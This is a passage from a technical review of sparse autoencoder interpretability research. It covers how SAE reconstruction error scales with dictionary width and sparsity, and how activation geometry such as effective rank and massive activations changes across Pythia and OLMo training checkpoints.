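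$F$ is less sensitive to dictionary width, but only with enough sparsity. In a small network trained on parity problems, $F$ levelled off as the dictionary widened if the L1 penalty weight was 0.1 or more, but kept growing at 0.01. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing $F$ only between networks analysed with identical settings. Identical L1 weights are not enough for comparing checkpoints, because the penalty weakens as activations grow. TopK is safer for this comparison.

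They also tracked $F$ during training, in a small network learning addition modulo 53. The network first memorised its examples and later learned to solve new ones, and $F$ fell sharply at that transition. A network can therefore gain ability while its effective number of features falls. No comparable result is known for a language model's pretraining. Because $F$ gives rare latents little weight, it could miss an increase in the number of rare features.

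### One concept, several latents over time

Crosscoders can also split a feature into latents that cover different stretches of training, which separate SAEs don't do. In the widest crosscoder for Pythia-160M, with 98,304 latents, Ge and colleagues found three latents that activate on long passages containing repeated text. Each exists for a different stretch of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly.

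Ge and colleagues then searched crosscoders of different widths for latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7 at any checkpoint. After step 2,000, almost exactly one latent represented the concept at each checkpoint, whatever the width. But the total number of latents that represented it at some point in training grew as the dictionary widened from 6,144 to 98,304.

Counting every latent in a crosscoder would overstate the number of concepts the model learned. If a wide crosscoder splits one lasting concept into five latents, each covering a different stretch of training, four features will seem to disappear and be replaced by others. Counting features separately at each checkpoint avoids this error.

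Ge and colleagues say such splitting is rare and found it mostly among latents that activate on many tokens. The latents in a series also activate on slightly different text, so the model may have been refining the concept. Ge and colleagues counted latents at different widths for only this one concept, so their count doesn't show how much splitting inflates the total for a whole dictionary.

### Fitting error against width

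To find the dictionary size a checkpoint needs, researchers can train SAEs with several widths and values of L0, fit a curve to their errors, and solve for the width that reaches a target. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 becomes simpler at a fixed $k$:

$$L(n,k) = A_k\,n^{-b_k} + e_k$$

$$A_k = e^{-0.50+0.26\log k}, \qquad b_k = 0.017+0.042\log k, \qquad e_k = e^{-1.32-0.085\log k}$$

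The exponent $b_k$ sets how fast the error falls with width, and $e_k$ is the floor. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected a floor, but including one made the fit much better. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise, whose error barely falls with width. Solving for width gives

$$n = \left(\frac{A_k}{L-e_k}\right)^{1/b_k}$$

With natural logarithms, the fit gives these widths for GPT-4:

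| L0 | Exponent | Floor | Width for 60% explained variance | Width for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 19.9% | 228,000 | 15.7 million |
| 64 | 0.192 | 18.8% | 67,000 | 1.9 million |
| 128 | 0.221 | 17.7% | 28,000 | 415,000 |

Different pairs of width and L0 can reach the same error at a given checkpoint, so the checkpoint has no single required width. To compare checkpoints at the same error, researchers can fix L0 and measure the width each one needs, or fix the width and measure the L0.

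The required width is also very sensitive to small measurement errors. At L0 = 32, lowering the target error from 40% to 39% raises the width by 37%, and lowering the target from 30% to 29% raises the width by 90%. Chance differences between training runs could make the widths at two checkpoints differ by up to a factor of two, so the fit needs several seeds.

Wider dictionaries also need more training tokens to converge. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of latents. If training stops too early for wide SAEs, the fitted exponent will be too small. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) notes this problem in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The Gemma Scope SAEs with about a million latents were trained on 16 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of the 60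 billion that the GPT-4 rule implies.

If the compute per token is proportional to an SAE's width, the total compute to train it grows as $n^{1.65}$, so with four widths, each four times the last, the widest takes about 90% of the compute. A study could train the three narrower SAEs at every checkpoint and the widest at only a few.

### What larger language models suggest

In an earlier scaling study, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) measured the total training loss of SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. With the best split of compute between dictionary width and training steps, the loss fell as a power law in compute. That loss combines reconstruction error with an L1 penalty, so it doesn't determine the width needed at a fixed L0.

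Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error at L0 = 32. The larger models also had a worse exponent, so widening the dictionary removed less of the error. If the exponent also worsened during training, late checkpoints would benefit less from extra width than early ones.

Model size is an imperfect guide to training time, however, because a larger model usually has more dimensions, and 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. The number of dimensions stays the same across checkpoints of one model, so a change in the exponent would be easier to attribute to learning.

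Later studies have compared layers and model families. *The Geometric Wall* reports that the exponent and the floor depend on the geometry of a layer's activations, even when SAEs of all widths train under the same stopping rule. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 433 interpretable features for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 14,022 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using one training procedure. These counts can't replace a fitted curve, because the two models differ in family as well as size and the counts include only latents that passed an interpretability test.

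### Two checkpoints with different exponents

Suppose researchers train SAEs at an early and a late checkpoint, all with L0 = 64, and fit these invented curves for the unexplained share $U$:

$$U_{\text{early}} = 0.10 + 1.60\,n^{-0.25} \qquad\qquad U_{\text{late}} = 0.10 + 0.566\,n^{-0.125}$$

| Dictionary width | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50% | 38% |
| 4,096 | 30% | 30% |
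| 65,536 | 20% | 24% |
| 1,048,576 | 15% | 20% |

With 4,096 latents, reconstruction would appear equally difficult at the early and late checkpoints. With 256 it would appear to get easier between them, and with 65,536 it would appear to get harder. To explain 80% of the variance, the early checkpoint needs 65,536 latents and the late one needs sixteen times as many. To explain 85%, the early checkpoint needs about a million and the late one 268 million, a figure too far beyond the fitted range to be taken literally.

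The floor is harder to estimate than the width. If the researchers had used only widths of 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 at the late checkpoint, the errors would be 30.0%, 26.8% and 24.1%. A curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.078 gives 30.0%, 26.9% and 24.1%, which is indistinguishable in practice. The two curves also imply fairly similar widths for 80% explained variance, about 1.05 million with a 10% floor and 720,000 with no floor. A reported rise in the floor during training is therefore weak evidence unless the widths cover several orders of magnitude.

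### Why the exponent could fall

Michaud and colleagues explain the power law by how often features occur. Suppose every feature is either present or absent, and missing one adds a squared error of 1 whenever it occurs. The best dictionary of $N$ latents then covers the $N$ most common features, and the error that remains is the combined frequency of the others. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then

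$$\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent of the error curve is therefore $\alpha$. If a model learns so many rare features that frequencies fall more slowly with rank, $\alpha$ gets smaller and extra width helps less. That could produce the change from 0.25 to 0.125 in the example.

Features with several dimensions could also produce it. If the error on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ with the number of latents $n_i$ assigned to it, and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the total error falls only as $N^{-\beta}$. The number of features found then grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold. A smaller exponent at a late checkpoint could therefore come from a larger number of rare features or from common features with more complicated shapes.

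Latent frequencies don't yet settle which it is. In two Gemma Scope SAEs, Michaud and colleagues measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 on a logarithmic plot of frequency against rank, and inferred an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. Frequencies can't keep falling that slowly forever, because their sum would grow without limit. The slopes, measured from the 100th to the 10,000th latent, are therefore weak evidence about the rarest features.

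### Error that wider dictionaries leave behind

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits the error of a single SAE into two parts. The linear error is $Bx$, where $B$ is a matrix fitted to predict the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. The nonlinear error is the rest.

If the SAE lacks a latent for a feature with direction $g$, its error contains that feature's contribution, roughly $g\,(g\cdot x)$ when $g$ has length one and features barely overlap. This is a linear function of $x$, so missing features should appear in the linear error. Mistakes about which latents to activate depend on thresholds and competition between latents, so a linear function of $x$ can't fully predict them.

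Engels and colleagues tried this on finished Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted the matrix on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. It predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and less for wider SAEs. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error was roughly constant across widths at a fixed L0, so widening the dictionary reduced almost only the linear part. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though few SAEs were available there.

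They then trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest but fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer missing features. The nonlinear part still raised the next-token loss about in proportion to its size. Choosing the active latents with a slower search algorithm reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

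A wider dictionary may not remove all the linear error either. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated their curves for Gemma 2 9B, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error. Splitting the error into linear and nonlinear parts therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much error additional latents could remove.

Suppose the activations are pure noise that varies equally in all directions, and an SAE with random decoder directions leaves a share $U$ of their variance unexplained even with the best values for its active latents. The best linear prediction of the error is then $Ux$, so the linear error accounts for $U^2$ of the variance and the nonlinear error for $U(1-U)$. At $U = 0.58$, these are 34% and 24%, although there are no features to find. Here the linear error points in exactly the same direction as the activation. In Engels and colleagues' SAEs, the cosine similarity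 between the two was only about 0.5, so the linear error was more than a shortened copy of the activation. Measuring this similarity at step 0 would also be useful.

If linear error grows during training and wider dictionaries remove most of the increase, the model has probably gained features that the narrower dictionary is too small to include. If linear error grows at every width, the model may have gained dense structure that varies on almost every token. Growth in nonlinear error would suggest that the encoder is making more mistakes, or that the activations contain more structure that a sum of sparse directions can't represent. A higher L0 might reduce nonlinear error, but a wider dictionary probably would not.

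### Common features first

If a dictionary is too narrow, it should learn the most common features and leave out the rest. Peng and colleagues proved a version of this in 2026. They assume that every activation is exactly $x = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are $M$ feature directions and $z$ has at most $K$ nonzero entries. They also assume that the directions overlap little enough that $z$ can be recovered from $x$.

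Suppose a dictionary has $m$ latents, fewer than $M$. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features beyond the $m$ most common. The theorem guarantees that the dictionary recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where the constant $C$ depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. Recovery means that some latent points in nearly the same direction and activates on nearly the same inputs.

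The theorem also assumes that the dictionary uses the true sparsity $K$ and that its squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its width. Exactly $K$ features must be active on every input, and no feature can always accompany another. For any set of active features, the strengths must vary over their whole range, with no combination too likely or too unlikely. A second theorem relaxes the assumption about features occurring together, for families in which a general feature is active whenever one of its specific versions is.

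The guarantee covers much less than the whole dictionary. If frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-s}$ with $s > 1$, then $T(m)$ is proportional to $m^{1-s}$, and the guaranteed number of features grows as $m^{1-1/s}$. With $s = 2$, making the dictionary a hundred times wider increases the guaranteed number of features only tenfold. Peng and colleagues recovered far more features than this in simulations, so the bound is probably loose.

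They also tested the prediction on two finished embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the decoder directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs matched a direction in every wider SAE with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. More common features were more likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. These results are consistent with the known disagreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds, which would mostly affect latents outside the shared set.

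### What this predicts for a model that keeps adding rare features

The theorem describes one fixed set of features, so applying it to training is an inference. If a model keeps its common features and adds rare ones, a dictionary of fixed width should mostly keep the same latents. The number of live latents could then stay constant while the number of features grows, and the new features would appear only as reconstruction error.

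The error added by features missing from the dictionary depends on their combined frequency. Suppose 50 features are active on each token, the dictionary covers all of them, and each active feature contributes equally to the variance. If the model then gains 100,000 features that the dictionary lacks, and each occurs once in a million tokens, they add only 0.1 active features per token and raise the unexplained share of variance by about 0.2 percentage points. If the same number of features each occur once in 10,000 tokens instead, they add ten per token and raise the unexplained share by about 17 points.

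New features also weaken the guarantee because they raise $T(m)$, so a feature must be more common to qualify. Since $p_i$ can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing once $C\,T(m)$ is above 1. If $C$ is at least 1, that happens when tokens contain more than one uncovered feature on average. The true sparsity $K$ also rises if more features are active at once, so an L0 that suited an early checkpoint may be too low at a late one. Training with several values of L0 would show whether it is.

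### What has been measured across checkpoints

Studies have applied most of these methods only to finished models:

| Measurement | Models | Use across checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Error by width and L0, with a floor (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-4 family | None |
| Linear and nonlinear error (Engels and colleagues) | Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 | None |
| Recovery of features by width (Peng and colleagues) | Two embedding models | None |
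| Effective features (Bereska and colleagues) | Pythia-70M, small networks | Only in a small arithmetic network |
| Crosscoders of several widths (Ge and colleagues) | Pythia-160M | 32 checkpoints, but L0 averaged over all of them |

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) comes closer to the necessary design. It reports separate SAEs for four layers at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, on text from the Pile that the models hadn't been trained on. But it has only one SAE for each layer and checkpoint, which is too few to fit a curve of error against width. It also has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, when most of the early fall in loss happens.

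None of these studies fits error against both width and L0 separately at successive checkpoints, so we don't yet know how the exponent, the floor and the required width change during a language model's training. A first test could use one middle layer of Pythia-160M at steps 0, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. With four widths and three values of L0, it would need 48 SAEs for each random seed.

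## Explaining the results by changes in the activations

Changes in the activations may explain why the sparsity–error curves rise or fall during training, since even a complete set of curves would not show the cause. Several studies have tracked properties of the activations through training, such as how many dimensions they occupy and how much their features depend on context. Changes in each property suggest whether SAE error should rise or fall at a fixed L0 and width. These predictions are inferences, because the studies rarely report SAE error at the same checkpoints.

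### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many dimensions share the activations' variance. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal component, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Twenty directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 20, and a single direction gives 1.

An SAE can reconstruct low-rank activations easily even if they contain no sparse features. Suppose that, after subtracting the mean, all activations lie in an $r$-dimensional subspace with perpendicular unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_r$. A TopK dictionary could have two latents for each vector, one pointing along $e_i$ and the other along $-e_i$, with values

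$$z_i^+ = \max(0,\, e_i\cdot x) \qquad\qquad z_i^- = \max(0,\, -e_i\cdot x)$$

At most one latent in each pair is active, so a token activates at most $r$ latents. If $r \le k$, TopK discards none of them, and

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (z_i^+ - z_i^-)\,e_i = \sum_{i=1}^{r} (e_i\cdot x)\,e_i = x$$

With $r = 20$ and $k = 32$, 40 latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly. Any other set of 20 perpendicular directions in the subspace would work equally well, so we can't learn anything about the model's features from these latents.

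Rank should also affect reconstruction error when it is greater than $k$. For activations with no structure and equal variance in $r$ dimensions, the earlier formula for pure noise, with 24,576 random latents and $k = 32$, gives an unexplained share of about 36% at $r = 200$ and 53% at $r = 400$. Doubling the rank therefore adds about 17 percentage points of error without any change in sparse structure.

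### Three phases in OLMo and Pythia

Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured effective rank during the training of OLMo 2 and Pythia models in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They ran 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens through each checkpoint and kept the last layer's activation for the last token. The loss fell almost steadily, but effective rank fell rapidly while the learning rate ramped up, then grew two- to threefold, and then fell again. They found the same three phases in intermediate layers and on other text. Late in the OLMo 2 7B run, they saw signs that effective rank rose and fell once more. If rank were the main influence on reconstruction, SAE error would fall, rise and fall again.

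Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model trained to classify inputs. The model separates common classes first, and directions that already carry a lot of variance grow fastest. Once it starts to learn rare classes, it reuses the dominant directions and effective rank falls. This final fall in rank disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had about as many dimensions as classes, or when squared error replaced cross-entropy as the loss. Real language models have skewed token frequencies and far fewer dimensions than tokens, so the mechanism plausibly applies to them, but the small model lacks attention and nonlinear layers.

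Low-variance directions can still be important after the rank falls. Keeping only the ten directions with the most variance cut Pythia-1B's accuracy on four-choice science questions from 84% to 23%, about the level of guessing. When those ten were removed instead, accuracy was 85%. An SAE could therefore reconstruct most of the variance at a late checkpoint and still lose much of what the model needs for its predictions.

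### Massive activations can mimic a fall in rank

*Features have life history. And we should care* gives effective rank for eight layers of two Pythia models, from 4,000 sampled activations per checkpoint:

| Step | 160M, layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 | 410M, layer 4 | Layer 11 | Layer 17 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 378 | 220 | 276 | 191 | 471 | 160 | 278 | 319 |
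| 40,000 | 298 | 59 | 98 | 85 | 504 | 22 | 56 | 174 |
| 80,000 | 257 | 47 | 78 | 84 | 440 | 11 | 27 | 152 |
| 120,000 | 224 | 55 | 73 | 28 | 382 | 7 | 14 | 195 |
| 143,000 | 205 | 55 | 78 | 13 | 367 | 6 | 14 | 181 |

Effective rank is lower at the end of training than at step 10,000 in every layer, which fits the final contraction that Li and colleagues describe. In three layers it ends below 32, the number of active latents in many of the SAEs discussed so far.

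However, a single dominant direction can produce most of such a fall. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, and the rest has effective rank $r_{\text{rest}}$, the total is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{r_{\text{rest}}^{\,1-w}}{w^{w}(1-w)^{1-w}}$$

With $w = 0.78$ and $r_{\text{rest}} = 300$, the effective rank is 5.9. One massive-activation direction could therefore explain the effective rank of 6 in layer 11 of Pythia-410M, even if the remaining variance occupies hundreds of dimensions.

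The same study's figures for Pythia-160M suggest that this happens. Dividing the largest coordinate in the sample by the average length of an activation gives a rough measure of how extreme the massive activations are:

| Step | Layer 2: ratio | Rank | Layer 5: ratio | Rank | Layer 8: ratio | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 378 | 7.2 | 220 | 5.7 | 276 |
| 40,000 | 5.4 | 298 | 15.3 | 59 | 11.7 | 98 |
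| 80,000 | 7.3 | 257 | 18.4 | 47 | 12.9 | 78 |
| 120,000 | 8.1 | 224 | 16.1 | 55 | 11.0 | 73 |
| 143,000 | 8.5 | 205 | 16.3 | 55 | 11.6 | 78 |

In layer 2, the ratio rises and rank falls from each checkpoint to the next. In layer 5, rank falls as the ratio rises until step 80,000, recovers slightly when the ratio drops, and then stays level while the ratio barely changes. Layer 8 follows the same pattern more loosely. Much of the late fall in rank at these layers may therefore reflect massive activations. If so, the fall should lower the total unexplained share but not the error outside the top component.

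The choice of text also affects the result. Delisle and Tan found 92.4% of the variance along one direction at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, which would limit effective rank to about 2.2, compared with 55 and 78 at the nearby layers in the table. The two text samples probably contain different shares of tokens with massive activations. Li and colleagues avoid most of these tokens by using only the last token of each passage, so the contraction they found is better evidence that the variance of ordinary tokens becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

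### A last layer with very few dimensions

Activations contract differently in layer 11, the last layer of Pythia-160M. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, their largest coordinate fell from 108 to 15 while their effective rank fell from 84 to 28, so growing massive activations can't have caused the drop in rank. By step 143,000 the rank was 13, while in the last layer of Pythia-410M it was still 181.

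*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) reports a similar difference between model sizes. In Pythia models with 160 million parameters or fewer, last-layer activations abruptly became more similar in direction late in training, around when the models stopped improving. This did not happen in larger models. A trend in SAE error at the last layer of a small Pythia model may therefore not appear in larger ones.

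This layer is also a test of the argument about low rank. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$ should reconstruct 13-dimensional activations perfectly, but replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions damaged predictions more than replacing them with their mean. The SAE regularly used only about 37 latents. *Features have life history. And we should care* attributes the failure to TopK SAEs being unable to cover a nearly even distribution in 13 dimensions. But if the activations really lay in 13 dimensions, 26 latents would be enough to reconstruct them.

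Activations with an effective rank of 13 can still vary in all 768 directions. For example, the effective rank is about 13 when ten directions share 97% of the variance equally and the other 758 share the remaining 3% equally. An SAE could then explain 97% of the variance and miss nearly everything in those 758 directions, which might include most of what the model needs to predict the next token.

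Undertraining is another possible cause, since the SAE was trained on at most 256,000 tokens. A control SAE trained on 1.28 million tokens used 38 latents and reconstructed the activations about as well as predicting their mean would. The study presents this as evidence that the failure comes from the layer itself. But 1.28 million is only about 1% of the 100 million tokens on which Inaba and colleagues trained each of their SAEs.

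### Linear and intrinsic dimension

Effective rank measures linear dimension, which can be larger than intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways activations can vary. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of one even if it winds through hundreds of linear dimensions. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, estimated intrinsic dimension from each activation's distances to its two nearest neighbours. Their estimates were on the order of ten, while capturing 99% of the variance took on the order of a thousand linear dimensions. In Pythia models of three sizes, intrinsic dimension changed sharply near training step 1,000, as performance on language tasks began to improve.

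*The Shape of Learning* (2023) reports that intrinsic dimension rises steeply early in training and then declines. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) predicts that intrinsic dimension will stay low or shrink during training, while linear rank can remain high.

Low linear rank helps an SAE even when its dictionary is narrow, but low intrinsic dimension may help only when the dictionary is wide. For example, if each of 50,000 tokens has one fixed activation, as in the input to the first layer, these activations have an intrinsic dimension of zero but can span all 768 linear dimensions of Pythia-160M. A dictionary with one latent per token could reconstruct each activation with a single active latent, but a narrow dictionary would reconstruct them poorly.

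### Two learning phases near step 1,000

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* divides Pythia's training into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase. Ge and colleagues compared each checkpoint's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions quickly came to match both, and the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach using only those frequencies. Most of the crosscoder's later latents began to form only after this, around step 1,000.

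They suggest that activations in the statistical phase are dense, which would make them hard to reconstruct from a few latents. But a model that predicts from token pairs needs only the current token, which a wide dictionary could represent with one latent. The same finding therefore supports predicting either high or low error before step 1,000, depending on whether the activations contain much information besides token identity.

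The turn in decoder directions near step 1,000 is weaker evidence of a change in difficulty. If all activations rotate in the same way, a newly trained SAE can reach the same error with its encoder and decoder weights rotated to match. Such a rotation would raise error only for an SAE that kept its old weights or had too little training to adapt.

Part of the turn may also be an artefact, because Ge and colleagues measured it on latents that mostly form around step 1,000. Before then, these latents have very short decoder vectors, whose directions may mean little. However, independent SAEs provide some evidence that the turn is real. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, about 50 long-lasting latents in each model already activated on much the same tokens at step 1,000 as at the end of training, but their decoder directions were close to random relative to the final ones. Ge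 and colleagues, by contrast, found that directions just after the turn still resemble the final ones. Both results can hold, because step 1,000 may fall during the turn and the other study's next checkpoint is step 10,000.

### Near-parallel activations in one GPT-2 run

Xu and colleagues found that, very early in one training run of GPT-2 small, the average cosine similarity between random activations rose almost to 1. Their progress measure, which compares a latent's top tokens with random ones, therefore dropped to nearly zero for every latent. Only one of the models they tested collapsed this severely, and they suspect that optimization settings contributed.

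Another possible cause is a large vector shared by all activations during the statistical phase. A model that has learned only how common each token is should make the same prediction everywhere, and such a vector would be enough to produce that prediction. The vector could make activations nearly parallel until the model learned to use the current token.

A large mean shared across activations inflates cosine similarity but not explained variance, so the collapse should briefly improve only cosine similarity. If explained variance falls, the large mean has probably left many latents dead.

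### How much of the space the latents fill

Ge and colleagues also measured how much a crosscoder's latents overlap at each checkpoint. For latent $i$ with decoder vector $w_i$ and unit direction $\hat{w}_i$, they define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes the latent itself, so $D_i$ is 1 for a latent perpendicular to all others and falls as others overlap with it. For example, three equally long vectors at 120° to each other in a plane each have $D_i = 2/3$, and these values sum to 2, the plane's number of dimensions. The total over all latents cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

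In Pythia-160M, with 98,304 latents, the total fell until about step 1,000 and then rose to roughly 540, or about 70% of the 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model compressing its initial features to make room for new ones. Pythia-6.9B followed the same trend but reached a smaller share, which they attribute to its narrower dictionary of only eight latents per dimension. The share therefore depends on the dictionary as well as the model.

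The total dimensionality also depends on how the crosscoder scales its latents. Two equally long vectors at 60° have a total dimensionality of 1.60. Tripling one vector and dividing its latent's activation values by three doesn't change the crosscoder's loss, but lowers the total to 1.28. Multiplying each decoder vector by its latent's typical activation value before computing $D_i$ would remove this dependence.

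More overlap should make it harder for the encoder to activate the right latents, so this result suggests a peak in error near step 1,000. But the latents could also overlap more because the activations have contracted into fewer dimensions, as in the first phase that Li and colleagues found. Such a contraction would make reconstruction easier, and measuring effective rank at the same checkpoints would show whether it happened.

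Late in training, total dimensionality stays high while effective rank falls. The two results are compatible because total dimensionality does not depend on how often a latent activates. Thousands of latents that rarely activate can keep it high while a few directions account for most of the variance.

### From single tokens to concepts

Xu and colleagues distinguish token-level features, which respond mainly to one token, from concept-level features, which respond to related tokens, such as "authentication" and "getRole()". In their SAEs, the top tokens of token-level latents had similar activations from the start, while those of concept-level latents became similar gradually. Because they chose these tokens at the final checkpoint, the method itself produces some rise in similarity towards the end. This should affect both kinds of latent, so it doesn't explain why the similarity starts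 so much higher for token-level latents.

Ge and colleagues found a similar order in Pythia-6.9B. Latents that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that detect repeated sequences or a particular context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Across 100 latents from Pythia-160M, a language model's ratings of each latent's complexity correlated only moderately with when the latent peaked ($r = 0.31$), so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

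As training progresses, the model adds contextual information to its representation of each token's identity. Each activation then combines more features, so reconstruction error should rise at a fixed L0, unless concept-level latents replace enough token-level ones to offset the increase.

Counts of active latents don't show which effect is larger. In layers 2, 5 and 8 of Pythia-160M, *Features have life history. And we should care* found 2,657 active latents at step 0, 2,768 at step 10,000 and 2,371 at the end of training. These counts include only latents that activate on at least 0.5% of tokens, so they would miss nearly all rare features.

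### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different error curves for newly trained SAEs at fixed L0 and width. The table covers only error outside the top component, because massive activations would otherwise distort the comparison. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that these activations develop during training. The boundaries between stages are approximate.

| Explanation | Early, to step 1,000 | Middle, to step 10,000 | Late | Measurement that would separate it |
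|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank changes | Falls | Rises | Falls | Error of PCA with $k$ components |
| Context is added to token identity | Low with a wide dictionary | Rises | Rises slowly or levels off | Error of a lookup table with one average activation per token |
| Dense activations become sparse | High | Falls | Low | Gap between a trained decoder and a fixed random one |
| Rare features accumulate | Level | Rises | Rises further | Whether a wider dictionary removes the rise |
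| Latents overlap most near step 1,000 | Rises | Falls | Level | Whether a slower search for the best latents removes the peak |
| Features only change direction | Level | Level | Level | Whether a peak appears only in SAEs with inherited weights |

Existing results count most against the idea that activations begin dense and become sparse. Heap and colleagues found similar explained variance at step 0 and in trained models, and excluding the dominant direction would probably lower the explained variance of the trained models. Activations could still become dense shortly after step 0 and sparse again later. The explained variance that Ge and colleagues plotted for 32 checkpoints doesn't show whether this happens, because L0 was free to vary.

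The other explanations can also operate together. For example, if rare features accumulate while effective rank falls, their effects on error could cancel and leave a flat curve. PCA error and lookup-table error would help detect this, and researchers can compute both at all 154 Pythia checkpoints without training an SAE. They could then train SAEs at the layers and checkpoints where the predictions differ most, such as a layer where PCA error falls late in training while lookup-table error rises. If SAE error fell there too, that would favour the explanation based on rank, while a rise would favour added context or rare features.
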